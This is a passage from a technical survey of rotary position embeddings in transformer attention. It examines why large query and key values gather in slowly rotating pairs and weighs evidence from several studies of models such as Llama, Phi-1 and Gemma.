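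They then took a model of the same size that they had trained themselves and dropped every contribution whose pair had rotated by a quarter turn or more. This removed about 71 percent of the multiplications in the dot products. Without retraining, the validation loss rose only from 2.906 to 2.937. The same pair can matter for nearby tokens and be dispensable for distant ones, and a single score per pair averages over both cases.

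### Queries and keys that cluster around one vector

Whether a large pair cancels depends on how constant its queries and keys are. The concentration ratio in *TriAttention*, R = |E[q]| / E[|q|], measures this before rotation. This ratio, called the mean resultant length in statistics, falls to 0 when the vectors point evenly in all directions. On Qwen3-8B, its average was between 0.977 and 0.980 for mathematics, code and chat, so the concentration depends little on the kind of text. According to the paper's main text, about 90 percent of heads in each domain have R above 0.95, but the appendix gives 84.7 percent.

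If the queries and keys of a head were exactly constant, the logit would depend on distance alone. *TriAttention* therefore puts the average vectors into the cosine formula to predict a curve of attention against distance:

ŝ(Δ) = Σ_i |E[q_i]| |E[k_i]| cos(θ_i Δ + φ_i)

where φ_i is now the angle between the average query and the average key in pair i. The curve may peak at short distances or long ones, depending on those averages.

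*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves a closely related result. If the query and key vary independently of each other, the average dot product at each distance is exactly the one computed from their averages. This holds whether or not the vectors are concentrated, but individual logits stay close to the average curve only if the vectors vary little. In real text, queries and keys are not fully independent, because the tokens they come from are related.

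To test the curve, *TriAttention* compared it with the actual logits in a text of about 10,000 tokens. For each query, it calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual logits at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and averaged the results over the queries. The correlation was 0.72 for the first head of the first layer of Qwen3-8B. Averaged over all heads, it was above 0.5 in models from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

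### What the distance curve leaves unexplained

The square of a correlation is the share of variance that a straight-line fit explains, so a correlation of 0.5 explains a quarter of the variance and one of 0.7 explains about half. On Qwen3-8B, the correlation exceeded 0.5 in 53.5 percent of heads, but it exceeded 0.7 in only 13 percent and 0.9 in only 0.8 percent. In most heads, the curve left more than half of the variation at the tested distances unexplained, even though most heads had an R above 0.95.

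The test is also lenient in two ways. It uses tokens at distances that double each time, which gives at most 14 tokens per query in a text of that length, so it barely tests how a head chooses between two tokens at nearly the same distance. Correlation is unaffected by scale, so it could be perfect even if the curve predicted a drop of 1 where the logits fell by 10.

High concentration and modest correlation can coexist because R doesn't reflect some of the variation that affects logits, such as differences in length. Two keys that point the same way with lengths of 1 and 3 have an R of exactly 1, but the longer one contributes three times as much. *TriAttention* found that some keys at a favoured distance received little attention because they were short, so it adds a term for length to its scoring formula.

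Variation in angle can also have a large effect. Suppose the keys in a pair all have the same length, but half point 11.5 degrees to one side of their average direction and half point 11.5 degrees to the other. R is then 0.98, about the average for Qwen3-8B. If the amplitude is 40, ignoring rotation, and the query points along the average direction, every key contributes 39.2 and the pair cancels out. If the query is instead at a right angle to that direction, half of the keys contribute 8 and half contribute −8. That gap of 16 is enough to determine the attention weights almost by itself.

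An experiment with cache compression gives some evidence that distance preferences matter for a model's answers. *TriAttention* limited Qwen3-8B to 2,048 cached tokens and used its formula to choose which ones to keep. The model solved 42.1 percent of problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with the full formula and 18.8 percent when the formula used only the lengths. The full formula combines the average query with each token's actual key, so it also uses the key's content, and the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to distance alone.

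### Why 5 percent of a large channel can be a lot

A channel affects attention weights through the differences between keys in that channel, multiplied by the query's value there, so a large query value amplifies small differences. For example, in a head of 128 channels, one channel might have a value of 20 in the query and values between 19 and 21 in the keys, a variation of 5 percent either way. Its contribution to the logit then ranges from 33.6 to 37.1, and this gap of 3.5 changes the ratio of two attention weights by a factor of about 34. In an ordinary channel with a query value of 1 and key values between −1 and 1, the contribution can change sign, but the gap is only 0.18 and the ratio changes by a factor of 1.2.

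A 5 percent variation in a large contribution outweighs a complete reversal of a small one if the large contribution is more than 20 times the size of the small one. Massive values can easily exceed that ratio because the dot product multiplies query and key values. A channel that is five times the average in both contributes about 25 times as much as an average channel. Such a channel can therefore still affect attention even if its contribution is nearly constant.

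*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives a formula that accounts for both factors. If one key replaces another, the mean squared change in the dot product is

E[(q · (k₁ − k₂))²] = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ E[q qᵀ] (k₁ − k₂)

When the key changes in a single channel, the mean squared change in the dot product is the average squared query value times the squared change in the key. If the query value is 20, moving the key from 20 to 21 changes the dot product by 20, but if the query value is 0.1, moving the key from 20 to 0 changes it by only 2. A plot of key norms would show a large channel in both cases.

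## Whether rotary encoding causes the concentration

Jin and colleagues' conclusion that RoPE causes the bands of large query and key channels combines two claims. Strong evidence supports the first, that RoPE makes the large channels line up across heads, at slow pairs. The evidence is incomplete for the second, that without RoPE no channel would grow so much larger than the rest.

### Four observations

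Jin and colleagues base their conclusion on four observations. The bands lie at the channel pairs that RoPE rotates slowly. They appear in queries and keys, which RoPE rotates, but not in values, which it does not rotate. Models without RoPE don't have them. And they form two clusters, one in each half of a head's channels.

The two clusters are good evidence that the pattern follows rotary pairs. Under the half-split layout, channels 50 and 114 of a 128-channel head are related only because RoPE rotates them together. If the large values had nothing to do with RoPE, finding them in channel 50 would be no reason to expect them in channel 114.

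The alignment across heads also suggests that RoPE causes the concentration. At the start of training, the weights of all channels are random numbers from the same distribution, and the training procedure treats every channel alike. In a head without RoPE, swapping two channels in both the queries and the keys changes no logit, so the channel numbers are arbitrary labels. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) makes the more general point that mixing a head's query channels with any invertible matrix, then undoing the mixing in the keys, leaves the attention scores unchanged. RoPE removes most of this freedom because it rotates each pair of channels at a fixed speed. In a model such as Llama-2-7B, nothing else distinguishes channel 60 from channel 10 in every head, so bands that run across heads must depend on RoPE. But the same argument would apply if the bands lay at fast pairs, so it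 doesn't explain why they form at slow ones.

The absence of bands in values is weaker evidence, because values differ from queries and keys in their role in attention as well as in not being rotated. OPT's queries and keys are a better comparison because they have the same role as Llama's but are not rotated. Jin and colleagues found no organised bands in them.

The comparison between models is observational. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT differ from the RoPE models in size, training text and often the type of normalisation, as well as in position encoding. GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX are the closest match in the survey. EleutherAI trained both on the same collection of text, and only GPT-NeoX, which uses RoPE, has the bands. But GPT-NeoX has 20 billion parameters, at least seven times as many as GPT-Neo, and GPT-Neo restricts attention to nearby tokens in every other layer.

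The survey recorded only visible stripes, so it could also miss large channels. A model without RoPE could have a few channels far above the average in each head, but if their indices differed between heads, the plot would show no stripe. The comparison therefore tests only whether large channels line up across heads.

### A pattern in the weights

Jin and colleagues found the bands in queries and keys before RoPE had rotated them. RoPE has no trainable parameters, so the bands must come from the learned weights. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* supports this by measuring each pair's energy in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where energy is the average squared amplitude of the pair's contribution to the logit. With random weights, the energy was nearly uniform across frequencies. After training, most of it lay in a restricted range of slow pairs.

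RoPE can therefore cause the concentration only indirectly, by changing which weights reduce the prediction error. An explanation has to show why training with rotation would produce larger values in the slowly rotating pairs than in the fast ones.

### Fast pairs as noise

Barbero and colleagues offer such an explanation. Suppose a head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word, which could be anywhere in the last 300 tokens. The query and the matching key point the same way in every pair, so without rotation each pair would add its full amplitude to the logit. With RoPE, the fastest pair adds 0.96 of its amplitude if the match is 6 tokens back, −0.91 at 9 tokens and 0.84 at 12. Over many distances, these contributions average about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.71 times the amplitude. The pair doesn't help the head recognise the word, and it changes the logits depending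 on how far back the word is.

In a head of Llama-2-7B, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions still contributes more than 99.9 percent of its amplitude to the attention score at a distance of 300 tokens. Matching by content therefore works much better in slow pairs. Barbero and colleagues argue that training pushes the norms of medium and fast pairs towards zero to limit how much their rotation disturbs this matching. Rotary encoding does not rotate value vectors, so this pressure does not apply to them.

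Their measurements fit this account. Gemma 7B had large slow pairs in every layer, though the first and last layers also used some fast pairs. The pattern was similar for Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic. In the first layer, most heads had a few narrow bands of high norm, mainly at slow pairs, but heads 5 and 8 had large fast pairs, especially in the keys. Head 5 makes each token attend to itself, and head 8 makes it attend to the previous token. A score that changes sharply with distance is useful in these heads, so the noise account does not predict that training would shrink their fast pairs.

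Llama 3.1 8B showed the same preference for slow pairs, again with no such pattern in the values. In its last layer, one of the four heads that Barbero and colleagues plotted used fast pairs much more than the other three did, and tokens in that head attend to themselves.

The two models use different bases, which helps to separate the effect of a pair's speed from that of its place in the head. Gemma's base is 10,000, and its high norms begin about 80 percent of the way from the fastest pair to the slowest, at about 0.0006 radians per token. Llama's base is 500,000, and its high norms begin earlier, at about pair 40 of 64. The frequency formula gives that pair a speed of 0.00027 radians per token, though the paper prints 0.0001. The speeds at which high norms begin therefore differ by a factor of about two between the models, much less than the speeds of pairs at the same relative place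 in the two heads. This suggests that speed matters, but the models also differ in training text, context length and other respects.

However, shrinking the fast pairs, as the noise account describes, cannot produce massive values by itself. Suppose training reduced every pair in a Llama-2-7B head to zero except the 18 that do not complete a turn within the context, and left these equal in size. Their channels would then be 64/18, or about 3.6, times the average, which is below the threshold of five. Passing the threshold would require some slow pairs to be much larger than others. The noise account doesn't predict this, because neighbouring slow pairs are almost equally good for matching content.

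### Training the same head with and without rotation

Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested the effect of rotation in a small controlled experiment. They trained an attention head to return the value matching each query from a random selection of keys and values. Training could freely adjust the query, key and value vectors. RoPE rotated the keys in one version but not in the other.

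With RoPE, the trained queries and keys had smaller entries in the fast channels. Removing the fastest channels barely changed the loss, while removing the slowest increased it greatly. Neither effect appeared without RoPE. Because the two versions differed only in rotation, this is direct evidence that training with RoPE can lead a model to make little use of fast channels. But the task was designed so that position was useless, and the experiment compared average sizes rather than counting channels above a threshold. The result supports the noise account but leaves the gap in it unfilled.

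Chiang and Yogatama then examined three language models, each with 128 channels per head. In all three, the weights that produce the queries grew larger from the fast channels to the slow ones. To find out which channels the models needed, Chiang and Yogatama gave each model questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and masked some channels in the heads that drew most on the documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three positions of the relevant document.

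| Channels masked | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| 16 fastest | 55.0 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| 32 fastest | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| 16 slowest | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| 32 slowest | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

The models answered about as well without the 32 fastest channels in these heads, a quarter of the total. In Llama and OLMo, the effect of masking the 16 slowest channels depended on how far the relevant document was from the question. When that document came last, right before the question, masking them did no harm in Llama and lowered OLMo's score by about one point. Qwen still lost about 39 points, so its slow channels must do something besides attending to distant text.

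These results show that the fast channels contribute little to long-distance retrieval in trained models, but not how the slow channels became large. Removing large channels would probably do more damage than removing small ones, whatever made them large.

### Biases and cone-shaped embeddings

Large channels are also nearly constant from token to token, which rotation alone doesn't explain. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* looked for the origin of near-constant queries and keys in heads that attend at a fixed short distance, such as to the previous token. It measured how much of the total squared size of a head's queries, or of its keys, lay along a single direction. In these heads, the share averaged over 90 percent for queries, keys or both in each of three models. The residual stream vectors and the weight matrices were far more varied, so the near-constancy must come from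 how the two combine.

In the first layer, where the inputs are the token embeddings, the cause differed between models. Qwen2.5-7B adds a learned bias to every query and key. If the bias is much larger than the part that depends on the token, all tokens get almost the same vector. The paper attributes the effect to such large biases, although one sentence reports that the token-dependent part measured larger. The bias entries of up to 402 in a smaller Qwen model, mentioned earlier, make this explanation plausible.

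Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B have no such biases. Their token embeddings lie roughly on a cone, so they all make a similar angle with one axis. The paper found embeddings tightly clustered in this sense in Gemma and moderately clustered in Llama. Suppose each embedding has a component of 10 along the axis and another of 10 at right angles to it, in a direction that depends on the word. Two embeddings can then be up to 90 degrees apart. If the key matrix multiplies the shared component by 5 and everything else by 0.5, every key has a fixed part of length 50 and a variable part of length 5, so all the keys lie within about 6 degrees of one direction.

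A bias or a cone can supply a large constant vector, but that vector's magnitude could be in any channel, not just in the slow pairs. The heads in the study also depended mainly on fast and medium pairs. Attention at the preferred distance fell more when the researchers stopped rotating six fast pairs than when they stopped rotating six slow ones. So the study explains how a query or key can be large and constant, but not why the magnitude gathers in slow pairs.

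RoPE can, however, lead training to make the constant part of the keys large. The rotation makes that part's contribution to the attention scores vary with distance, so it can make a head attend more to tokens at certain distances. Without RoPE, the constant part cancels in the softmax, so enlarging it would not reduce the loss.

### Outlier channels from absolute positions

Earlier work found large channels in models without RoPE, though in the residual stream rather than in queries and keys. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) studied BERT and RoBERTa, two masked language models with learned absolute position embeddings. Channel 557 held the smallest value in 96.6 percent of BERT's token vectors, and channel 588 held the largest value in every RoBERTa vector. The same channels were extreme in the models' position embeddings,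 though in BERT only in the embedding for the first position.

Luo and colleagues then trained two RoBERTa models from scratch, one with position embeddings and one without. The model with them developed an outlier channel, which held the largest value in 83 percent of vectors, and the model without them did not. Testing whether RoPE causes the concentration requires this kind of comparison, but this one has a serious weakness. RoBERTa has no causal mask, so it can't detect word order without position embeddings. The model without them had a perplexity of 354, against 4.3 for the other, and it may have lacked the outlier because it had learned so little.

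*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) gives a rival explanation for these outliers, linking them to how often tokens occur in the training text, which is unrelated to rotation frequency. But if position embeddings can produce outlier channels in the residual stream, RoPE may be one instance of a wider tendency for position information to concentrate in a few channels.

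### Changing the data or the frequencies

Two recent sets of training runs show what determines which pairs become large. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* kept RoPE fixed and varied the data. Each sequence had 4,096 numbers divided into blocks, and each number was its block's value, +1 or −1, plus random noise. A small attention model had to reproduce the number that appeared 16 positions earlier. Only the block length changed between runs, from 32 to 2,048. As the blocks grew longer, the energy moved to slower pairs. The average frequency, on a logarithmic scale, was close to 3.02 divided by the block length.

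The paper derives a similar rule. As distance grows, a pair's rotation separates tokens more and more clearly until it reaches half a turn, after which the cosine repeats earlier values. If the relevant information lies within a distance W, the most useful pair is the fastest one that stays within half a turn over that distance:

θ = π / W

For a width of 2,048 tokens, this gives 0.0015 radians per token, which is the speed of pair 45 in a head of Llama-2-7B. The constant π is close to the measured 3.02. Under the noise account, slow pairs are large only because they disturb content matching least, so the slowest pair should be the best. Under this rule, the best pair should be somewhat faster, because slow pairs are large for their ability to distinguish distances over a useful range. Text contains dependencies of many lengths, so the rule doesn't predict a single frequency for language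 models.

In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) kept the data fixed and changed the rotation speeds. They trained language models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, some with ordinary RoPE and some in which training could adjust the speed of each pair. The fastest pairs stayed close to their original speeds, while the slowest almost stopped rotating. This is consistent with the idea that content matching works best without rotation.

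One pair in the adjustable models also came to contribute far more to the logit than the others, and its contribution depended almost entirely on distance. Across four model sizes and three training lengths, this pair took about 2.2 times the training length to make a full turn, so it turned about 163 degrees over the context. This is close to the half turn in the rule above, with W equal to the whole context. Models of the same size with ordinary RoPE had no dominant pair, and their positional contributions were much smaller and spread over several pairs. Changing only the frequencies can therefore change how strongly the logit depends on a single pair. However, Karypis and colleagues measured average contributions to the logit rather than channel norms.

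They also summarise a 2026 study by Oka and colleagues, who found that a band of high-norm pairs appears early in training and that its location depends on both the base and the training length. Jonasson derives a bound on the frequency of large slow pairs that also depends on the context length. These results link the band's location to both the rotation speeds and the data, so RoPE is only part of the cause.

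### What would settle the matter

The missing experiment would train the same language model several times, on the same text and from several random starts, changing only the position encoding, and measure query and key norms in each version. Researchers have trained models with different encodings, but the two comparisons described here don't include those norms. Barbero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B models from scratch with RoPE at two bases and with no position encoding. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was 4.46 with a base of 10,000, 4.45 with 500,000 and 4.86 with no encoding. Because of the causal mask, the model without an encoding still learned well, unlike the RoBERTa model of Luo and colleagues. *AdaRoPE* (2026) compares benchmark scores for models trained with RoPE, with RoPE on only some channels, with no encoding, and with ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each logit in proportion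 to distance.

The two bases in the Gemma runs would allow a precise test of whether the band begins at a fixed rotation speed, as the comparison of Gemma 7B with Llama 3.1 suggests. If it does, it should begin near pair 102 of 128 with a base of 10,000 and near pair 72 with a base of 500,000. If it begins at the same pair with both bases, rotation speed does not determine its location.

To test the claim about size, the comparison between models with and without RoPE should also use a measure that mixing channels leaves unchanged, such as the singular values of the matrix that combines a head's query and key weights, which show how strongly the head's scores depend on its main directions. Counting massive values isn't enough, because a head without RoPE can mix its channels freely and could have one dominant direction spread over all 128 channels, none of which would look large. If the singular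 values are as uneven without RoPE as with it, RoPE only gathers existing magnitude into particular channels, but if they are much more even without RoPE, then RoPE creates the imbalance. Removing RoPE from a trained model wouldn't answer this, because its weights would still have whatever pattern training produced.

Tracking the norms through training would help distinguish explanations of how the imbalance develops. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) proposes that when a pattern of distances becomes useful for prediction early on, the pairs that express it receive the strongest gradients and grow rapidly. The paper assigns each frequency to one distance, which is too simple because every pair contributes at every distance. But early growth could still reinforce itself, because the gradient on a query pair is proportional to the length of the key pair it is multiplied by, and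 vice versa. This would explain why a few slow pairs become larger than their neighbours, which the noise account can't explain. If this is right, the large pairs should grow well beyond their initial size, whereas the noise account mainly predicts that fast pairs will shrink.

Li used 22 saved checkpoints from each of two small Pythia models, which apply RoPE to a quarter of their channels. In both models, strong attention to the previous token appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, and so did a sign of rotation in the weights of the responsible head. Li measured the combined query and key matrix rather than the norms of individual pairs. As a first check, researchers could measure those norms in the same checkpoints without training new models.

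## Slow rotary pairs that lower the scores of distant tokens

The noise account explains why training would shrink fast pairs, but not why a few slow pairs grow so large. Jonasson suggests that large slow pairs serve to make distant tokens score lower than near ones. He calls a pair with this effect a rotary offset feature. Its average contribution to the logit is lower at every other distance in the training context than at distance zero, though it doesn't have to fall steadily.

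### Deriving the two bounds

Take one rotary pair and average its queries and its keys over a text, before rotation. Let A be the product of the lengths of these two averages, divided by √d. Let φ be the angle from the average query to the average key, measured from 0 to 2π, with exact alignment counted as 2π. If the pair turns θ radians per token, and queries and keys vary independently, the pair's average contribution at distance Δ is

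A cos(φ − θΔ)

The plus sign in Jonasson's printed formula would produce an upper limit on the angle, not the lower limit that he reports.

As distance grows, rotation reduces the angle from its starting value φ. If φ is between 0 and π, the query at first turns towards the key. The contribution rises immediately and the pair fails the test. If φ is between π and 2π, the contribution falls until the two arrows point in opposite directions, which takes a rotation of φ − π. The cosine is symmetrical around its lowest point, so the contribution needs another φ − π to climb back to its starting value. In a training context of L tokens the pair rotates by θL, so it stays below its starting value only if θL is less than 2(φ − π). Rearranged, this is the bound on the angle:

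φ > π + θL/2

Since φ can't exceed 2π, the bound on the frequency follows:

θ < 2π/L

A rotary offset feature must therefore be a pair that does not complete a turn within the training context. Jonasson notes that earlier researchers found the same limit while studying why models fail on texts longer than those in training.

### The slow pairs of Phi-1

Phi-1 has 16 rotary pairs per head, a base of 10,000 and a context of 2,048 tokens. The frequency formula gives pair 10 a rotation of 6.48 radians over the context (Jonasson prints 6.38), slightly more than a full turn of 6.28 radians, so only pairs 11 to 15 are slow enough to stay under one turn. Jonasson compared the lengths of the average key vectors in each pair across all heads. The greatest length rose sharply from pair 10 to pair 11, where the bound predicts a change.

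The table applies the angle bound to these five pairs. Its last column shows the most that the contribution can fall below its starting value when the angle is exactly at the limit.

| Pair | Rotation over 2,048 tokens | Lower limit on the angle | Largest fall at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.64 | 4.96 | 1.25 A |
| 12 | 2.05 | 4.17 | 0.48 A |
| 13 | 1.15 | 3.72 | 0.16 A |
| 14 | 0.65 | 3.47 | 0.05 A |
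| 15 | 0.36 | 3.32 | 0.02 A |

Pair 12 turns 0.001 radians per token. If its angle is 4.3, a little above the limit, its cosine is −0.40 at distance zero and −0.99 at 1,024 tokens. It reaches −1 at about 1,158 tokens and then rises to −0.63 at the end of the context, still below where it began. With an angle of 4.0, the cosine would start at −0.65 and end at −0.37. From about 1,717 tokens onwards, the pair would lower the scores of distant tokens less than those of the nearest ones.

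### One head with and without pair 12

For one Phi-1 head, Jonasson added up the average contributions of all the rotary pairs at each distance, then repeated the sum without pair 12, which is large in this head. Leaving the pair out mostly shifted the logits by a constant at short distances, but at long distances it exposed peaks in the sum of the other pairs that would have made the head attend to distant tokens at certain intervals.

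The other pairs peak again at greater distances because their rotations repeat. At a distance of 628 tokens, for example, pairs 0, 4 and 8 of Phi-1 have completed almost exactly 100, 10 and 1 turns. All three contribute nearly the same as at distance zero, so together they can't distinguish a token 628 places back from the current one.

Suppose A is 10 for pair 12 and the angle is again 4.3. Over the first 50 tokens, the pair's contribution goes from −4.0 to −4.5, a change so small that most of the contribution cancels in the softmax. At 628 tokens the contribution is −8.6, which is 4.6 lower than at distance zero. This reduces the token's weight relative to a token at distance zero by a factor of about 100. The pair can therefore suppress the later peaks without much effect on how the head chooses between nearby tokens.

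By the end of the context, pair 12 has regained much of what it lost, but Jonasson points out that the total stays low there because the other pairs do not all peak together as they do at short distances. He found pair 12 at a similar angle in many other heads and layers of Phi-1. In the head he examined, pair 12 also helps to select attention sinks.

### How many of the large pairs satisfy the bounds

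To test the bounds more widely, Jonasson counted a rotary pair as an outlier if its average key vector was longer than a set threshold. He calculated the recall of each bound, which is the share of outliers that satisfy it. If 95 of a model's 100 outliers were slow enough, the recall of the frequency bound would be 0.95. The last column uses an angle bound relaxed by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees.

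| Model | Length threshold | Outliers | Recall, frequency | Recall, angle | Recall, relaxed angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 6 | 634 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Phi-1 | 9 | 252 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Phi-1 | 12 | 46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6 | 1,242 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9 | 730 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Llama-2-7B | 12 | 180 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 | 640 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
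| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9 | 464 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 12 | 352 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Jonasson counts each shared rotary key in DeepSeek 16 times, once for each query head that uses it, so the 640 outliers are only 40 different pairs.

A rule that selected every pair would have perfect recall, so these figures mean little without the share of pairs that each bound allows. In Llama-2-7B, pairs 46 to 63 are slow enough to satisfy the frequency bound, which matches the 28 percent that Jonasson reports. Choosing that many pairs at random would catch about 28 percent of the outliers, whereas the bound catches at least 95 percent. The angle bound allows about a third of all possible angles, so about a third of the outliers would satisfy it if their angles were random, compared with the 66 to 100 percent in the table.

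High recall means that nearly all the outliers are slow pairs, but most slow pairs are not outliers. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads and therefore 18,432 slow pairs. At the lowest threshold, about 1,180 of these, or 6 percent, are outliers. The share is about 16 percent in Phi-1 and 15 percent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The frequency bound shows where a large pair can be a rotary offset feature, but not which heads will have one.

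Relaxing the angle bound raises recall a lot, so many outliers lie just below the bound. Strictly speaking, these pairs are not rotary offset features, but the practical difference is small. If pair 12 of Phi-1 is 0.1 radians below the bound, its contribution exceeds the starting value only over the last 200 tokens of the context. Distances that long make up about 1 percent of all query-key combinations in a full training sequence, so training has little chance to correct the angle.

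### Angles close to the limit

Jonasson concludes that rotary offset features are the main reason for outliers among slow pairs. The frequency results can't establish this, because the noise account also predicts large slow pairs, as does Barbero and colleagues' view that these pairs carry meaning. The angles are more specific evidence, since there is no obvious reason for a pair that only matched content to satisfy the angle bound.

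However, Jonasson found that the outliers cluster around the lower limit, which his account doesn't explain well. If the purpose were to lower the scores of the most distant tokens as much as possible, the best angle would be 3π/2 + θL/2. For pair 12 that is about 5.74, and the contribution would fall by 1.71 A between the start and the end of the context. At the lower limit of 4.17, the contribution falls by at most 0.48 A and returns to its starting value by the end, so the pair suppresses tokens in the middle of the context most.

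For the slowest pairs, the contribution to the score barely changes with distance when the angle is near the limit. In the table for Phi-1, the contribution of pair 15 falls by at most 0.02 A. Even if A were 10, this would change the ratio of two attention weights by less than a fifth. Such a pair meets the definition but does little to lower the scores of distant tokens, so its size needs another explanation.

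Training may favour a negative average contribution for its own sake. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) reports that queries and keys form tight clusters on opposite sides of the origin, with negative dot products between them. The angle between exactly opposite clusters is π, or 3.14, and the limits for the slowest pairs are only slightly higher. Some of the agreement with the angle bound may therefore come from this opposition, which could help a head single out attention sinks.

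### What the average vectors conceal

Both bounds apply to average queries and keys, but individual tokens can behave differently. Suppose the average angle for pair 12 is 4.3, which satisfies the bound, but half of the keys are at 4.8 and half at 3.8, all with the same length. For the first half, the cosine falls from 0.09 at distance zero to −0.93 at the end of the context. For the second half, it starts at −0.79 and ends at −0.18, so these keys violate the bound and score higher at the far end than nearby.

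The two groups also differ by 0.88 at distance zero. If the pair has a large amplitude, this difference would strongly affect which nearby tokens the head attends to. A pair can thus both lower the average score of distant tokens and distinguish between kinds of token.

### Llama 3 after context extension

The frequency bound depends on the context length, and a model's published context may be much longer than the one used for most of its training. Jonasson's figures for DeepSeek-V2-Lite correspond to a context of 4,096 tokens, where 9 of the model's 32 rotary pairs are slow enough. With 32,768 tokens and the same rotation speeds, only 2 pairs would be slow enough.

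Llama 3 is a useful test because Meta first trained it with a context of 8,192 tokens and then extended the context to 131,072. With a base of 500,000, the bound for the original context allows pairs 35 to 63. If the rotation speeds had stayed the same, the bound for the extended context would allow only pairs 49 to 63.

But the extension also changed the speeds. FlashInfer, a software library for running language models, lists a scale of 8 and an old context length of 8,192 among its settings for Llama 3.1. Pairs that need more than 8,192 tokens for a full turn now rotate at one-eighth of their original speed, while the fastest pairs keep theirs. The slowed pairs are the ones that satisfied the bound for the original context. Since the context grew by a factor of 16, their total rotation across the full context only doubled, and pairs 39 to 63 still satisfy the bound.

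Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, measured where the large pairs lie before and after the extension. For each head, they found the pair that was most often the longest across the tokens of a text, then averaged the numbers of these pairs over all heads and layers. This average, the band index, was 43.4 in Llama 3 and 40.5 in the extended model. Each figure satisfies the bound for that model's rotation speeds. Combining the new context length with the old speeds would give an incorrect bound, which the extended model's figure would not satisfy.

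The bound shifted by four pairs towards slower rotation, but the band shifted by three pairs towards faster rotation. This suggests that the extended model inherited its large pairs from the original training. In a small model that Oka and colleagues trained, the band was absent after the first pass through the data, visible by the sixth, and then stable until the end.

An inherited pair may also stop being a rotary offset feature in the longer context. For pair 40, the lower limit on the angle rises from 4.26 to 5.39 radians. At an angle of 4.3 radians, the pair would meet the original limit, but in the extended model its contribution would exceed its starting value beyond about 68,000 tokens. The band index identifies the longest pair but not its angle, so it can't show whether the extra training corrected this.

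### Bands that the frequency bound does not predict

Oka and colleagues also measured the band index of four other pretrained models. They propose a more specific rule than Jonasson's, choosing the pair whose cosine varies most over the training context. That pair makes 0.58 of a turn over the context. The table compares both rules' predictions with the measurements.

| Model | Fastest pair allowed by the frequency bound | Pair that varies most | Measured band index |
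|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (128 pairs) | 100 | 107 | 116.7 |
| Llama 2 | 46 | 49 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3 | 41 | 43 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3 | 35 | 38 | 43.4 |
| Phi-3 | 34 | 36 | 36.7 |

All five models satisfy the frequency bound. In each one, the measured band is slower than the pair that varies most. Oka and colleagues multiply their prediction by about 1.1 to make it fit.

Their own small models, trained on Wikipedia text with several bases and context lengths, are harder to reconcile with either rule. Each cell in the next table gives the measured band index, followed in brackets by the fastest pair that Jonasson's bound allows.

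| Training context | Base 10,000 | Base 500,000 | Base 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 30.1 (31) | 17.0 (22) | 15.4 (21) |
| 1,024 | 46.1 (36) | 18.3 (25) | 11.1 (24) |
| 2,048 | 52.1 (41) | 16.6 (29) | 11.6 (27) |

The first cell is inconclusive, because Oka and colleagues number these models' pairs from 1 in their formula, which could move the limit by one. But all six models with a base of 500,000 or more have a band index well on the fast side of the limit. With a context of 2,048 tokens and a base of 1,000,000, a pair at the measured index would complete about 26 turns. It would rotate nearly 150 times faster than the corresponding pair in the model with a base of 10,000, although both models had the same training text and context length and similar perplexities. The variance rule also fails in that case, because it puts the band at about pair 29.

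The averaging may explain part of the discrepancy. Every head has a longest pair, even if it is barely longer than the rest, and heads that attend to the previous token can have large fast pairs. Averaging the index over such heads and others with large slow pairs could give a value that describes neither group. But Oka and colleagues also plotted queries from heads that attend by content, and the band moved towards faster pairs there too as the base increased. Jonasson tested only models with a base of 10,000, so his high recall may not carry over to small models trained with much larger bases.

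## Whether the large channels carry position or content

In a common account, proposed by Barbero and colleagues after studying Gemma 7B, attention heads use fast RoPE pairs to attend by position and slow pairs to match content. The reason is that a fast pair's contribution changes sharply from one token to the next, while a slow pair's barely changes over short distances. Massive values lie mostly in slow pairs, so on this account they should carry content. But if many of them are rotary offset features, as Jonasson argues, they also lower the scores of distant tokens, which is a positional effect.

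A formula in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* helps to separate the two roles. For a pair with query (q₁, q₂) and key (k₁, k₂), the contribution to the dot product at distance Δ is

a cos(θΔ) + b sin(θΔ), with a = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ and b = q₁k₂ − q₂k₁

The coefficients a and b depend only on the tokens, and the cosine and sine depend only on the distance. A pair carries content to the extent that a and b vary from key to key, and position to the extent that the cosine and sine vary. If none of them varies much, the pair adds nearly the same amount to every logit and carries little content or position. This can happen over short distances when a large, slowly rotating pair has nearly constant queries and keys.

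### Building a previous-token head from fast pairs

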